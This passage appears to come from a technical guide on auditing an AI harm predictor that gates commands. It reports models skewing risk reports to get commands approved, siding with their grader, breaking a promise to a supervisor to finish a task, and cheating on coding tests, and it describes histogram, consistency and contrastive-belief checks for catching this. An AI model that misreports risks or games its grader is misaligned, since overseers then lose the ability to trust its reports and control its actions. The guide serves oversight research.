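Plotting a histogram of the reports requires no new questions or random runs. If the predictor gains from approval, or if c is too low, reports pile up just below τ. Suppose that in a log of 10,000 reports, we would expect about 200 between 0.09 and 0.10 based on the neighbouring parts of the histogram, but there are 600. If the extra 400 are commands with a true risk of 15%, the harm rate among the 600 will be about 13.2% instead of 9.5%. With 600 outcomes the standard error is about 1.2 points, so this 3.7-point gap can be detected from the log alone.

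Exaggeration is harder to detect because a predictor that gains from blocks might report any value above the blocking threshold τ, such as 0.12 or 0.99. A shortage of reports just below τ is a clearer sign, but the commands that would have filled that range were blocked, so they have no outcomes to check.

A pile doesn't always have a strategic cause. A predictor that tends to report round numbers will produce one at 0.10 whatever the threshold is. The auditor can move τ to 0.13 and see whether the pile moves too. If the predictor learned the old threshold in training, though, the pile may not move until the predictor is retrained.

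Inflated reports don't always bunch just above the bar either. Lovén and colleagues repeated their experiment with a selection rule that favoured higher-confidence answers among those clearing the bar. At bars of 0.5 and 0.7, the bunching reversed because the choices moved towards the top of the scale. The reports were still inflated, so a histogram without that bunching is weak evidence of honesty.

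### Check that related probabilities fit together

The probability that two things both happen must equal the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Suppose a predictor gives a 40% chance that someone still uses a branch, a 50% chance that deleting it loses work if someone does, and a 30% chance that both are true. The first two numbers imply that the third should be 20%.

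*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures such a mismatch by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Applying its formula to this example, a trader who bets at about 43%, 57% and 25%, which do fit together, beats the predictor's total logarithmic score by about 0.0135 whatever happens. (The bet on lost work is off if nobody uses the branch.)

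Other checks only compare two reported risks. The risk of losing work by deleting ten branches can't be lower than the risk from deleting one of them, and the chance of harm within a week can't exceed the chance within a month. Splitting a risk into parts also helps because an auditor can check some parts without running the command, for example by asking the team whether anyone uses a branch.

This test detects a headline number that doesn't match the beliefs behind it, which can happen when only the headline number determines whether the command runs. It misses errors that are consistent with one another, so a predictor that reports 60%, 50% and 30% passes even if the true chance of losing work is 15%. A predictor can also fail the test just because of poor arithmetic.

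### Telling a mistake from a lie

Sampled outcomes can show that a report of 0.40 for harmless deletions is wrong, but not whether the predictor believed it. The telling sign of dishonesty is that the predictor's reports change with its incentives while the evidence stays the same.

For a predictor trained by reinforcement learning, the auditor can retrain two copies from the same checkpoint on the same commands and outcomes, one with c = −0.09 and one with c = 0. If the copy with c = 0 reports higher risks, the score caused the difference. To test how the predictor responds to evidence, the auditor can tell it that the server makes nightly backups, without changing the score. A sincere predictor will then lower its estimate of lost work.

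Even then, the direction of the movement matters, so an auditor should write down the expected direction before the test. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models judge 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe, and varied one sentence about what the scores would mean for the model that had written them. The largest shift came when the judges were told that high scores would lead to that model's release to millions of users. Gupta and colleagues had expected stricter judging, but one judge's rate of "unsafe" verdicts on borderline responses fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. The judge was sensitive to the wording, but its verdicts didn't move in the direction expected of a strategic judge. A keyword search of that judge's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences in any of its 4,560 judgments, so reading a model's reasoning is no substitute for the test.

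### An experiment with opposite beliefs

A capable model may notice that a threshold in a prompt is part of a test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* by changing the model's beliefs before the test began. They tested whether models do what they think is rewarded by their grader, the automated process that scores outputs in training.

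The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one behaviour and another authority, such as the company's leadership, wanted the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then did the same task, and the difference in their behaviour measured how far the model sided with the grader. Early trials that instilled a belief about only one authority had not worked, because the model tended to assume that the other authorities shared the same preference. A model that followed the grader could therefore also have been trying to please the user.

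The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, applies the method to four checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. Each checkpoint had 36 trained copies, one for each combination of three harmless coding-style points, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Over the run, the models increasingly sided with the grader, while the gaps between other authorities changed little.

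Another test checked the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The method also identified models that had learned to cheat on coding tests during training by Redwood Research, a safety research group. On one point of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. The gap rose less for Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to 15.

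None of this shows that harm predictors skew their reports. The models chose how to write code and whether to keep a promise. They weren't asked for probabilities, and their answers didn't determine whether an action was blocked. The rising trend comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the beliefs reliably affected behaviour, so finding no gap in a new model could mean that the training had failed.

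The design carries over to a gate. One copy of the predictor could learn from documents that the grader rewards reports that get commands approved, while the security team prefers blocks. The other copy could learn the reverse. Both would then report on the same blocked commands. Neither belief is relevant to whether a command does harm, so honest reports should be the same from both copies, provided the documents contain no information about how dangerous any command is.

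### From pattern to next check

| Observed pattern | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The calibration plot is good but stops at τ | reports on blocked commands may be right or wrong | run a random sample, or use a sandbox |
| The sampled harm rate differs from the reports, which don't move with the stated threshold | sincere error from missing outcomes, or a fixed habit from training | add the new outcomes to the training data and see whether the reports follow |
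| Reports move with the threshold and equally with an irrelevant number | anchoring | take the number out of the prompt |
| Reports move with the threshold but not with an irrelevant number | an incentive, or a threshold read as evidence | state that the threshold is random, then try opposite beliefs |
| Reports pile up just below τ and do harm more often than reported | a stake in approval, or c too low | compare c with −τ(1 − τ), then move τ |
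| Few reports fall just below τ | a stake in blocks, c too high, or rounding | run a sample of commands reported above τ |
| Related probabilities don't fit together | poor arithmetic, or a shaded headline number | ask for each part in a separate conversation with no gate attached |
| Copies with opposite beliefs about the grader report different risks | reports follow what the model thinks earns reward | repeat on earlier checkpoints to find when the gap appeared |
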